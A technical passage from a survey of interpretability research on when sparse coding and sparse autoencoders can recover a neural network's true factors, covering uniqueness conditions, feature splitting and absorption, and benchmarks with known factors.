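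The weights must vary among tasks that use the same factors. If every task that used wheels and windows used them in equal amounts, the single coordinate u would be enough for all those tasks, and the network could keep the two factors blended.

For each factor, the tasks that do not use it must together use all the other factors. Suppose some tasks use only wheels and others use both wheels and windows, but none uses only windows. The network could then learn "wheel" and "window plus half of wheel" as its coordinates. The first group of tasks would still need one coordinate and the second group two, so the sparsity limit would not rule out the mixed "window" coordinate.

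The theorem does not require the factors to be independent. This is a considerable advantage because factors such as wheels and windows often occur together, and a method that relies on independence may separate them wrongly. In a test on rendered images of simple objects with known factors, a practical version of the method still recovered the factors when they were strongly correlated. The results of independent component analysis, a standard method that assumes independence, got much worse.

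The proof assumes infinitely many tasks and an exact limit on the number of coordinates. The practical version replaces the limit with a penalty similar to L1. Fumero and colleagues proposed a related method in 2023 that also uses sparse predictors over a shared representation. Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, point out that the experiments for both methods used more than 100,000 tasks. They also prove that recovery up to a linear map needs only as many tasks with independent weights as there are factors. To recover individual factors, they replace sparsity with the causal assumption that some factors help determine the label, others result from it, and the division changes from task to task.

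The 1,000 ImageNet classes can be treated as 1,000 tasks on a shared representation, but standard classifier training does not limit how many coordinates each class uses, so it lacks this pressure to align coordinates with factors. The theorem therefore supports a way of training networks more than a way of interpreting existing ones.

### When a sparse code is unique

Dictionary learning applies to existing networks and assumes that only a few factors are active for each input. In the easier case, where the dictionary D is already known, the question is whether two different codes, each with at most k non-zero coefficients, could give the same activation.

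Suppose they do, and let u be the difference between them. Then Du = 0, and u has at most 2k non-zero entries. Take the entry uᵢ with the largest absolute value and multiply Du by atom i, which gives

uᵢ + Σ uⱼ (Dᵢ · Dⱼ) = 0, summed over all j other than i.

Let μ be the largest overlap |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| between any two atoms. The sum has at most 2k − 1 non-zero terms, each no larger than μ|uᵢ|, so |uᵢ| ≤ (2k − 1)μ|uᵢ|. If μ < 1/(2k − 1), this inequality holds only when uᵢ = 0, so the two codes are the same.

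This is the classic uniqueness condition from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The condition is strict. With an overlap of 0.15, it guarantees uniqueness only for up to 3 active factors. The largest overlap in a large dictionary also cannot be arbitrarily small. For p atoms in m dimensions, it is at least √((p − m)/(m(p − 1))). This limit, called the Welch bound, is close to 1/√m when p is much larger than m.

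| Active factors k | Overlap must be below | Dimensions needed for a very large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | about 10 |
| 3 | 0.200 | about 25 |
| 10 | 0.053 | about 360 |
| 20 | 0.026 | about 1,500 |

With 16,000 atoms in the 768 dimensions of ViT-B/16, the largest overlap between two atoms is at least 0.035 in any arrangement, so the condition cannot guarantee recovery of more than 14 active factors. The guarantee will cover fewer factors for real dictionaries, because their atoms are not arranged to minimise the largest overlap.

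Recovery can still succeed when the condition fails, partly because μ depends only on the pair of atoms that overlap most. If "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" overlap by 0.9, the guarantee covers only one active factor, even for photographs of bicycles, which involve neither.

The proof also allows for the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and all the interference has the same sign. Among 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap is around 0.2, but a typical one is only 0.036, and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With 19 other factors active at strength 1, the worst-case interference on a reading is 3.8, while the typical interference is about 0.16.

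Other results from compressed sensing take advantage of this by asking only for recovery with high probability. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give the condition for N factors, at most K of them active, in M dimensions as

M > constant × K log(N/K).

For 20 active factors out of 16,000, K log(N/K) is about 134. Even if the constant were 5, the 768 dimensions of ViT-B/16 would be enough.

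Whether factors can be recovered also depends on how they are read out. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map that must work for every combination of k active factors needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². Sparse optimisation, which solves for the whole code at once, can work with a width that grows linearly with k, up to a logarithmic factor. A linear readout may therefore fail on factors that a better method could recover.

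All of this assumes that the dictionary is known, which is never true for a trained network. A guarantee that codes are unique within a dictionary does not help to choose between dictionaries. In the earlier example, "wheel" and "window" are at right angles, so every code over those two atoms is unique. Adding a "bus" atom gives a second dictionary, in which each image also has a unique code with at most one non-zero coefficient. The first dictionary represents a bus as a combination of "wheel" and "window", while the second represents it as a single atom.

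Learning the dictionary itself therefore needs a condition on the data. If every activation had exactly one active factor, the activations would lie along separate rays from the origin, and each ray would be an atom. If two factors were active at a time, each pair would span a plane. Activations for images with wheels and windows would lie in one plane, those for images with wheels and spokes would lie in another, and the wheel atom would be the line where the planes meet. If wheels occurred only with windows, there would be only one plane, and many pairs of directions in it would fit the data. So factors have to occur in different combinations, much as Lachapelle and colleagues require of their tasks. Klindt and colleagues cite dictionary-learning theorems by which sparse codes match the true factors, up to order and scale, when the theorems' conditions hold.

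### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

An SAE computes its code in one step, so guarantees for sparse coding do not automatically apply to it. The simplest case stores two factors in one number, f₁ − f₂. If only one factor is active at a time, ReLU(f₁ − f₂) gives the first and ReLU(f₂ − f₁) gives the second. Shi and colleagues note that as such factors become sparser, this readout comes closer to recovering them perfectly, while the best linear readout explains at most half of each factor's variance.

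*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers when two opposing factors are active together. In its example, three factors share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the true values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it shrinks the strongest factor to a fifth of its true value and omits the next strongest. No other decoder could do better from this activation alone, because the true code and the wrong one both produce it.

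In a second example, three factors point in directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, with true values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). This time the one-step encoder causes part of the error. Sparse coding with a small penalty would come close to (0.4, 0.2, 0), which rebuilds the activation exactly but isn't the true code either.

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE recovers the factors when they are extremely sparse and no two of their directions overlap positively. At this level of sparsity, almost every non-zero input has a single active factor. The readings for the other factors are then zero or negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. If the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are factors, this solution is also the only optimal one, apart from the order of the atoms.

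The condition on overlaps is restrictive, because a space of m dimensions has room for at most 2m non-zero directions without any positive overlaps. For ViT-B/16 that is 1,536 factors, but under the linear representation hypothesis, as Costa and colleagues define it, there are far more factors than dimensions. Cui and colleagues' simulation has 200 factors in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could meet the condition. Each SAE atom in the simulation still responded to fewer factors as the factors became sparser, so the trend also appears where the theorem's condition fails, but the proof does not explain why.

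Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover a wider family of methods by simplifying the loss. They replace the full reconstruction error with the error on inputs that have exactly one active factor. If there are n factors and each is absent with probability at least S, they prove that for 1 − S ≤ 1/n the two losses differ by at most

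n²C(1 − S)²,

where C is the largest possible error on any single input.

The condition means that at most one factor is active per input on average. When the average is exactly one, the bound equals C, so it adds nothing to knowing the largest possible error. The bound becomes useful when factors are rarer. With an average of 0.1 active factors per input, the difference is at most 0.01C. The synthetic benchmark in the same paper has 1,000 factors, each active 1% of the time, which gives an average of ten. This is far outside the range that the theorem covers, but some of the SAEs still recovered about 85% of the factors.

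Even within that range, minimising the simplified loss does not guarantee recovery. Tang and colleagues show that the loss is zero whenever the SAE can rebuild each factor's direction on its own, and many SAEs can do that without having an atom for any true factor. For "wheel" = (1, 0) and "window" = (0, 1), take an encoder with

z₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂).

Both coefficients are positive for bicycles and for houses, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and a suitable linear decoder undoes the mixing with zero error, even though every coefficient is a blend. The simplified loss has no penalty on the code, so it does not discourage this solution. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, says the paper shows that only true recovery minimises the simplified loss, but the paper's theorem on zero loss contradicts that.

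Training can also stop at a poor solution. In Tang and colleagues' example, one atom responds to two factors, wheels and windows, and the other atom never responds. The SAE then rebuilds a bicycle as half a wheel and half a window. Slightly changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement, so the gradient is zero. Tang and colleagues prove that such points exist for a large class of ways to group factors into mixed atoms. These points may not be true local minima, because changing the encoder and decoder together might still help, but training can at least slow down there. They propose feature anchoring, which ties some atoms to directions the researcher already knows.

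A proof about optimal solutions gives little information about which solution training reaches. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) analyse the training process. Their algorithm adjusts an offset for each atom during training so that the atom is active neither too often nor too rarely. They prove that the algorithm recovers all the factors when activations are sparse, non-negative combinations of directions and meet further statistical conditions. They also ran an extended version on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it found more consistent atoms across repeated runs than TopK did. This result is encouraging, though k-means atoms were also stable.

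### Joining the proofs

Klindt and colleagues combine several of these results into a single argument for interpreting networks. They set it out in the 2025 preprint and then in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The argument has three steps:

1. A network trained to classify represents the true factors up to a linear map, by Reizinger and colleagues' theorem.
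2. The factors are sparse, so compressed sensing and sparse coding can recover them from that representation, even if there are more factors than dimensions.
3. Since nobody knows the true factors of a real network, researchers test the result by measuring how interpretable the atoms are to people.

The preprint offers evidence that representations are additive by comparing ViT-B/16's activation for a picture containing both an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its activations for separate pictures of each. Across ten such examples, the sum matched the combined picture's activation significantly better than a baseline did. Adding the pictures' pixels gave no such advantage.

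If the three steps could be combined, they would explain why SAEs find readable atoms and why those atoms should be called the network's factors. But the theorem behind the first step requires as many dimensions as factors, while the second step is interesting mainly when there are fewer dimensions than factors. The preprint describes this mismatch as an open question.

The mismatch affects the proof at its first equation. Suppose there are N factors but the activation has only M dimensions, with M smaller than N. If the class vectors vary in all N dimensions, the true log-ratios between classes do too, and the activation cannot reproduce them, so the network can't reach the optimum the proof starts from. If the class vectors vary in only M dimensions, the network can reach that optimum and its activation is still linear in z, but the activation contains only the M combinations of factors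 that help tell the classes apart.

A second mismatch is that compressed sensing needs sparsity, with most factors zero or at least negligible, but under a von Mises–Fisher distribution each factor is nonzero with probability 1. The same z therefore cannot satisfy both theorems exactly, which the preprint also lists as a limitation.

A different model of the data fixes some of this. Suppose that factors are either present or absent, and independent of one another within each class. The log-ratio between two classes is then a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, however sparse the factors are. If M dimensions are enough to express those weights for all classes, and the final layer can add its own constants, then by the earlier argument the activation is again a linear function of the factors. But two factors can still have the same direction. If spokes and handlebars are equally strong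 evidence for or against every class, they get the same direction, and no form of sparse coding can separate them. The guarantees from compressed sensing assume directions that differ about as much as random ones, and training a classifier need not produce such directions.

Training may not reach the global optimum even in simple simulations. When Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers on data that matched their assumptions, a linear readout explained 99.8% of the variation in the factors when there were 5, but only 82% when there were 20. Tighter clusters also made recovery worse. With 5 factors, raising κ from 10 to 50 reduced the explained variation from 99.7% to 66%.

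They suggest that when κ is high, the samples within a class may overlap too much, leaving too little variation within each class to learn from. The theorem's reliance on graded probabilities also suggests this. For two classes with vectors at right angles, the odds at the centre of one class are e^κ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1 for κ = 10 and 5 × 10²¹ to 1 for κ = 50. Errors in such extreme probabilities barely affect the loss. Under the natural clustering assumption, real classes overlap little, so the better the assumption fits, the less a network gains from representing the differences within a class. A large network that fits its training labels almost perfectly has the same problem.

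The proof also requires each class to form a single cluster. If a class has several clusters, as Carbonnelle assumes, p(z | c) is a sum of exponentials. Its logarithm is not linear in z, so the activation need not be linear either. Other departures from the proof's assumptions matter less. With Gaussian clusters in place of von Mises–Fisher ones, a linear readout still explained 99.6% of the variation, probably because the log-ratio between two Gaussians of equal spread is also linear. With Laplace distributions, whose log-ratio is not linear, the figure fell to 85%.

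The guarantees in the second step apply to sparse coding, not to the SAEs that most researchers use. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an SAE's simple encoder cannot achieve optimal recovery, and they recommend more powerful encoders. A purely additive representation also loses information about which properties go together. "Blue" plus "triangle" plus "red" plus "square" is the same sum whether the triangle is blue or red, so even perfect recovery of these four factors would not show which shape is which color.

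The third step depends on true factors being more interpretable than mixtures of them, so that human tests, such as spotting the odd word out in a list, can be used to judge whether the true factors were recovered. This is plausible for a mixture of elephants and balls, but less so for a mixture of wheels and windows, which people would immediately recognise as a bus.

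## What the sparsity objective produces on any data

The proofs above assume that true sparse factors exist and show when a method will find them, but nobody can check that assumption for a trained network. One can also start from the objective and work out which dictionaries minimise it, without assuming anything about where the activations came from. If every optimal dictionary has some property regardless of the data, finding that property in an SAE is not evidence about the network.

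Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, does this for sparse coding with non-negative coefficients, atoms of length one and a learned offset d. The objective is the average over activations of

‖x − Dz − d‖² + c‖z‖₁.

Dorrell assumes the best possible code for every activation and ignores the limits of an SAE's one-step encoder.

### A condition on pairs of atoms

Suppose a dictionary has atoms for "dog" and "labrador", and the labrador atom is active only when the dog atom is. Now make a small change. Lower each dog coefficient by ε times the labrador coefficient, and add ε times the dog atom to the labrador atom. The reconstructions stay the same, because

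(z_dog − ε z_lab) D_dog + z_lab (D_lab + ε D_dog) = z_dog D_dog + z_lab D_lab.

The dog coefficients have become smaller. The labrador atom is now slightly longer than one, by about ε D_dog · D_lab, and scaling it back raises the labrador coefficients in the same proportion. Altogether the average L1 norm changes by

−ε (1 − D_dog · D_lab) × (average of z_lab).

This is negative unless the two atoms point in exactly the same direction, so the original dictionary was not optimal. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains an atom that is active only when another atom is.

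The argument breaks down if the labrador atom is sometimes active without the dog atom, because the change would then make some dog coefficients negative. Raising all the dog coefficients by a constant would fix that, and the offset could absorb the constant, but the higher coefficients add to the penalty. Comparing this cost with the saving gives a general condition. Let uⱼ be the coefficient of atom j divided by its own average over all inputs. For any two atoms i and j, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

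smallest uⱼ ≤ 1 − Dᵢ · Dⱼ ≤ largest uⱼ,

where the smallest and largest values are over inputs for which atom i is inactive.

The full condition treats all the other atoms together. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For each atom i, the list of numbers 1 − Dᵢ · Dⱼ, one for every other atom j, must lie in the convex hull of the lists of uⱼ observed while atom i is inactive:

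(1 − Dᵢ · Dⱼ)ⱼ ∈ Conv{(uⱼ)ⱼ : zᵢ = 0}.

Rare, independent atoms easily satisfy the condition. If an atom is active at strength 1 on 1% of inputs, its u is either 0 or 100, while 1 − Dᵢ · Dⱼ is never more than 2. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also satisfy it if their atoms are at right angles and some inputs belong to no category. Strongly correlated atoms can satisfy it too, if each is sometimes strongly active without the other and both are sometimes inactive at once. Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on artificial data with varying overlap between the true directions, and the atoms mixed the factors only where the condition predicted it.

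The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. Both dictionaries in the wheels and windows example satisfy it, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Splitting and absorption

In one well-known case of feature splitting, a larger SAE replaced an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text characters, with separate atoms for base64 digits, base64 letters and base64 strings that encode ordinary (ASCII) text. The condition rules out keeping the broad atom alongside the narrow ones, because each narrow atom would then be active only when the broad one was. Narrow atoms that replace the broad one satisfy the condition when they are mutually exclusive.

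In feature absorption, the broad atom remains in the dictionary but is inactive on some inputs where it should be active. For example, an atom for words starting with S may be inactive on "short", which has its own atom. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two factors at right angles, both of strength 1, in which the second occurs only with the first. The dictionary can change gradually from one atom per factor to one atom for "first factor alone" and another for "both factors". Reconstruction remains exact throughout, while the penalty falls. With atoms of length one, the L1 norm for an input with both factors drops from 2 to about 1.41.

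Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". For example, the dog atom comes to mean "dog, but not a labrador". Sparse coding would return these mutually exclusive categories even if the network represented dogs and labradors with two directions that are active together, so splitting is not evidence that a network lacks hierarchies.

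Splitting doesn't require a hierarchy either. Shi and colleagues report a construction by Makelov and co-workers in which the data come from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed atoms achieved a lower total of error and penalty than the best two-atom dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra atoms don't represent finer concepts, since the data had only two clusters.

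A pattern can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each atom is inactive, because no small change to the existing atoms would then improve the objective. A larger penalty lets more such patterns remain. The lack of an atom for a factor is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks that factor. Hierarchies are again an exception. If the dictionary has a dog atom but no labrador atom, the dog atom must tilt towards the missing labrador direction.

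### Opposed pairs and finer categories

Some properties are not sparse, such as brightness, which every photograph has to some degree. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2, Sun and colleagues found atoms that were active on 10 to 50% of tokens and came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The pairs disappeared in an SAE that allowed negative coefficients. Dorrell explains this by solving the problem for activations that vary along a single line.

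If five equally common images have brightness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the penalty is small enough for almost exact reconstruction, a single atom with the offset at 1 needs coefficients of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. With the offset at 3, a "brighter" atom needs 1 and 2 for the bright images and a "darker" atom needs 1 and 2 for the dark ones, for a total of 6. The total is the sum of distances from the offset, which is smallest when the offset is the median. At most half of the data lie on each side of the median, which fits the finding that these dense atoms were never active on more than half of the tokens. If more than half of the values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum, and one atom is enough.

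Two atoms that point in opposite directions along one line may therefore look like two factors when there is only one. The pair does show that the activations vary along that line on a large share of inputs, because one atom would be enough to represent a rarely active property.

The same reasoning applies in many dimensions. If a reconstruction uses two atoms with different directions, a single atom pointing straight at the result would have a smaller coefficient than the two together, as with the "bus" atom. With unlimited atoms, an optimal dictionary therefore needs only one active atom per input. Two inputs can share an atom only if they lie in the same direction from the offset. Activations within c/2 of the offset need no atom. Once an optimal dictionary of a given size leaves no error longer than c/2, adding more atoms does not improve the objective.

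Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, and only four atoms became active, one for each arm. If the data fill the space instead of lying along a few rays, the atoms can keep getting narrower.

In this limit, a method that assumes sparsity clusters the inputs by direction. It assigns each input a single label and a strength, whether or not the activations form separate groups. An SAE trained on a real network is far from the limit because it has many fewer atoms than training activations, but enlarging the dictionary moves it closer. If "maths" splits into "geometry" and "topology" in a larger SAE, the split alone is weak evidence that the network distinguishes the two subjects, though it may well do so.

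### The condition on a real SAE

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small. The test data were about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used in training. None of the 14 million ordered pairs among the 3,700 most active atoms violated the condition. Dorrell also tried larger sets of up to 100 atoms each and found no violations, although that search was far from exhaustive.

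To check that violations were possible, Dorrell applied the same SAE to layers it had not been trained on:

| Layer | Share of variance left unexplained | Pairs breaking the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One atom responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it is active so often that an atom for "as" and "like" is never active without it. On OpenWebText, when the grammatical atoms in such pairs are active, the foreign-word atom is almost always inactive. The hierarchy therefore comes from applying the SAE to unfamiliar text, and the test could detect, with little compute, that an SAE no longer suits its data.

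The 14 million successes are weaker evidence that the SAE has reached an optimum than their number might suggest, because the pairwise condition is easy to meet. It never requires a value more than twice the atom's average, and an atom active on 0.5% of tokens typically has an active value 200 times its average. A single token on which the narrow atom is active without the broad one can be enough for a pair to pass. Layers 7 and 9 also pass, although the SAE leaves about twice as much variance unexplained there as on its own layer.

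### The price of single-factor atoms

Dorrell's condition describes which dictionaries can be optimal, but not how much is lost by requiring each atom to match a single factor. Mencattini and colleagues measure this loss in their work on the rate-distortion-polysemanticity tradeoff. They treat the code as a message from which a receiver reconstructs the activation. The rate is the average L0, which represents the message's length, and the distortion is the average squared error.

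Their definition of polysemanticity assumes that the true factor directions are known. An atom's score is 1 minus its largest squared cosine with any true direction, and the dictionary's score is the average over its atoms. The dictionary scores 0 if every atom matches a single factor. An atom that mixes two orthogonal factors equally scores 1/2.

For dictionaries of single-factor atoms, the sum of distortion and rate equals the average number of active factors, as in the wheels and windows example. Each active factor either appears in the code, where it adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, where it adds 1 to the squared error. Lowering either quantity therefore raises the other by the same amount.

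A joint atom can avoid this exchange. Suppose two factors are at right angles, each with strength 1. Both are active with probability 0.3, only the first with probability 0.2, only the second with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.4. The dictionary has two atoms and may use only one per input.

| Atoms | Error if both are active | Error if only the first is | Error if only the second is | Distortion | Rate | Polysemanticity |
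|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| First, joint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second, joint | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

In the first row, distortion and rate sum to 0.9, the average number of active factors. Replacing the second factor's atom with a joint atom cuts the distortion from 0.3 to 0.1 and also lowers the rate. To do at least as well with separate atoms, the dictionary would have to use two atoms for some inputs. Using both whenever both factors are active reduces the distortion to zero, at a rate of 0.9.

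In general, the joint atom in the second row is better than separate atoms if both factors occur together more often than the second occurs alone. Positive correlation between the factors is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Two independent factors that are each present on 60% of inputs occur together on 36%, while the second occurs alone on only 24%, so the joint atom is better. If two factors occur together on 5% of inputs and each occurs alone on 10%, separate atoms are better, even though the factors are positively correlated (independent factors this common would occur together on only about 2% of inputs).

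Mencattini and colleagues also analyze the case of three factors and two atoms. Similar inequalities determine when the best dictionary merges two factors and when it has a joint atom plus an atom for one of its parts. Merging in a dictionary with too few atoms is known as hedging. They count the joint atom plus an atom for one of its parts as a form of splitting, so small dictionaries can show splitting too.

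These results rely on several simplifications:

- the true factors are at right angles, so there is no superposition;
- each factor is either absent or present at strength 1;
- the encoder and decoder have no offsets;
- each atom is a sum of whole factors, and so is each reconstruction.

Without the last assumption, the joint atom would look even better. If the dictionary could use it at half strength when only the second factor is active, the error for those inputs would be 0.5 instead of 1, and the distortion would fall to 0.05.

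A penalty on polysemanticity also raised the distortion or the rate in a simulation that allowed more general atoms, with 20 factors in six dimensions. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising either one requires different training data, not a better architecture. This holds when the best dictionary already mixes factors and researchers judge dictionaries only by error and L0. Researchers who want to interpret the atoms may accept a somewhat higher error.

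### Encoders and the shapes of concepts

The results so far assume the best code for each activation, but an SAE has to compute its code in one step. Hindupur and colleagues show how this further restricts what an atom can match. They describe ReLU as projecting the readings Wx + b onto the nearest vector with no negative entries, and TopK as projecting them onto the nearest such vector with at most K non-zero entries. The set the encoder projects onto helps determine where in activation space each atom is active.

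For ReLU and JumpReLU, that region has a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE without an encoder offset, doubling an activation doubles every reading and keeps the readings in the same order. The region is therefore made of cones, and its atoms cannot separate concepts that differ only in the length of their activations.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the flat boundaries on six clusters in two dimensions, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternating between distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. The three far clusters form a triangle with the near ones inside, so a straight line can separate any far cluster from the rest, but not a near one. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 only if an atom is active for every member of a cluster and for nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on a far cluster but no more than about 0.5 on a near one. TopK can in principle separate clusters by angle,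 but many of its best atoms scored poorly on both near and far clusters, so training evidently doesn't always find a suitable region even when the architecture allows one.

A second experiment used five clusters, which spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The encoders that can vary the number of active atoms mostly explained more than 80% of it for all five clusters.

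To handle both problems, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE that gives each atom a reference point and computes the code from the activation's distances to these points. The coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, but the number that are non-zero can vary. Each atom is active in a region around its reference point, and the best atoms scored 1 on both the near and the far cluster.

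SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, which is close to assuming natural clustering. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on concepts that formed separate clusters, and they acknowledge that they concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts. But a factor like "wheel" is shared by vehicles whose activations may lie far apart, so SpaDE might need several atoms for it, one for each region where wheels occur.

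### What a strange atom reveals

An unexpected atom is good evidence about the network only if the objective and the encoder would not have produced it anyway. They would produce gaps in a broad atom anyway, so such gaps are not good evidence about the network. The gaps are not evidence of superposition either, since absorption occurs without it in Shi and colleagues' worked case, which has two factors at right angles in two dimensions.

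An intervention can provide better evidence. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Chanin and co-workers in which one atom of an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". If the gap were in the network itself, the model should have had trouble with the first letter of that word, but the information was in a different atom, one for the word "short". Removing that atom reduced the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score for the wrong letters, by more than 6, while removing any other atom changed it by less than 0.5.

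Chanin and co-workers then found the direction that a linear readout uses to recognise words beginning with S, and took only that component out of the "short" atom. Removing the atom then no longer had the effect. So the network was using a shared "starts with S" direction for a word on which the SAE's "starts with S" atom was inactive. This is strong evidence of absorption, but only for one atom in one SAE. In a wider survey of SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35%, but that figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand and covers only the task of naming first letters.

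A strange atom can also come from the network itself. If two factors usually occur together, the network may learn to store them along a single direction. A dictionary with one joint atom then describes the network correctly, even though the data contain two factors. But a dictionary with too few atoms could contain a very similar atom because it merged two separate directions. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by reconstruction error and sparsity, so they need to find out whether the network ever represents or uses one factor without the other.

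## Experiments with factors known in advance

Researchers who generate the activations themselves know which factors they contain. They usually choose a direction for each factor, decide at random which factors are active for each input and how strongly, and add up the active directions, scaled by their strengths. They train an SAE on these sums alone, then compare its atoms with the original directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

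Activations built this way satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so if an SAE still misses the factors, a failure of that hypothesis can't be the reason. Success is less informative because it shows that the SAE works on activations built this way, but no experiment of this kind can show that activations in a real network are formed this way.

### Superposition in small networks

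The toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 used known factors to find out what a network does with them. Each input is a list z of 20 factor values. A value is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into an activation x of only 5 numbers and then tries to restore it:

x = Wz

z′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Column i of W is the direction the network learns for factor i. Training minimises the squared error, with each factor weighted 0.7 times as much as the one before.

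Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important factors at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the factors were. With the ReLU, it did the same for dense factors, but as they became sparser it stored more than five. At first it put the extra ones in opposed pairs, where one direction is the negative of the other. A larger version with 80 factors in 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

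A small calculation shows why sparsity matters when only one dimension is available for two equally important factors, each active with probability p. Storing one factor perfectly and always guessing the average for the other gives a squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing the difference between the two, with the ReLU readout that Shi and colleagues describe, produces an error only when both are active, for an average of p²/3. This second method is better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about nine times smaller.

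So superposition can happen, at least in a network trained to reproduce every factor in its input. Networks that classify buses or predict words are not trained to do this, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Good reconstructions from the wrong atoms

Later experiments fixed the directions in advance and tested the SAE instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) say in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that most of these experiments used only about twice as many factors as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many atoms as dimensions. They therefore drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 factors active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 atoms and the correct average L0, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

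When all factors were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 factors had an atom with a similarity above 0.8. (In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random atoms would have a similarity of about 0.35.)

TopK recovered the factors, so the data did determine their directions, and the other three designs failed to find them. Without TopK's result, those failures could have meant that the factors were not recoverable, because the test had no spare dimensions. By the compressed-sensing estimate K log(N/K), 20 active factors out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions times some constant. Korznikov and colleagues think a hard limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. That is plausible, but the number of active factors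 varied from input to input with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so TopK's fixed 20 was wrong for most inputs.

In a second version of the data, the most common factors were active on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the factors and the other three designs 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance.

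These percentages weight every factor equally, whereas explained variance depends more on the factors that are active most often. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 9% of factors account for about 59% of all the times a factor is active, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well while missing most of the factors, which is a bigger problem if the researcher is looking for a rare one.

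The factors in this experiment are independent. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder, but this is doubtful for the Matryoshka SAE, whose objective assumes that some factors are more general than others. In this experiment no factor is more general than another, yet the objective still requires the first few atoms to reconstruct the whole input on their own.

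### Correlation, hierarchy and overlap

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to be closer to what a language model might contain. It has 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Of the 16,384 factors, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. In a tree, a factor like "labrador" can be active only when its parent "dog" is, and siblings such as "labrador" and "poodle" are never active together. The benchmark also includes weak random correlations between factors. A typical factor overlaps with its nearest neighbour by 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion factors would overlap by about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

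They recommend SAEs with 4,096 atoms, fewer than the number of factors, because they expect the same to be true of SAEs for language models. The main scores are:

- explained variance;
- the matching score, which pairs each atom with a different factor so as to maximise the total similarity, and then averages the similarity over the pairs;
- uniqueness, the number of different factors that are the best match of some atom, divided by the number of atoms;
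- F1, which is 1 if an atom is active on exactly the inputs where its best-matching factor is.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best matching and F1 scores but poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which Costa and colleagues proposed, explained the most variance but did poorly on the other two measures. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fell between these two, with similar results.

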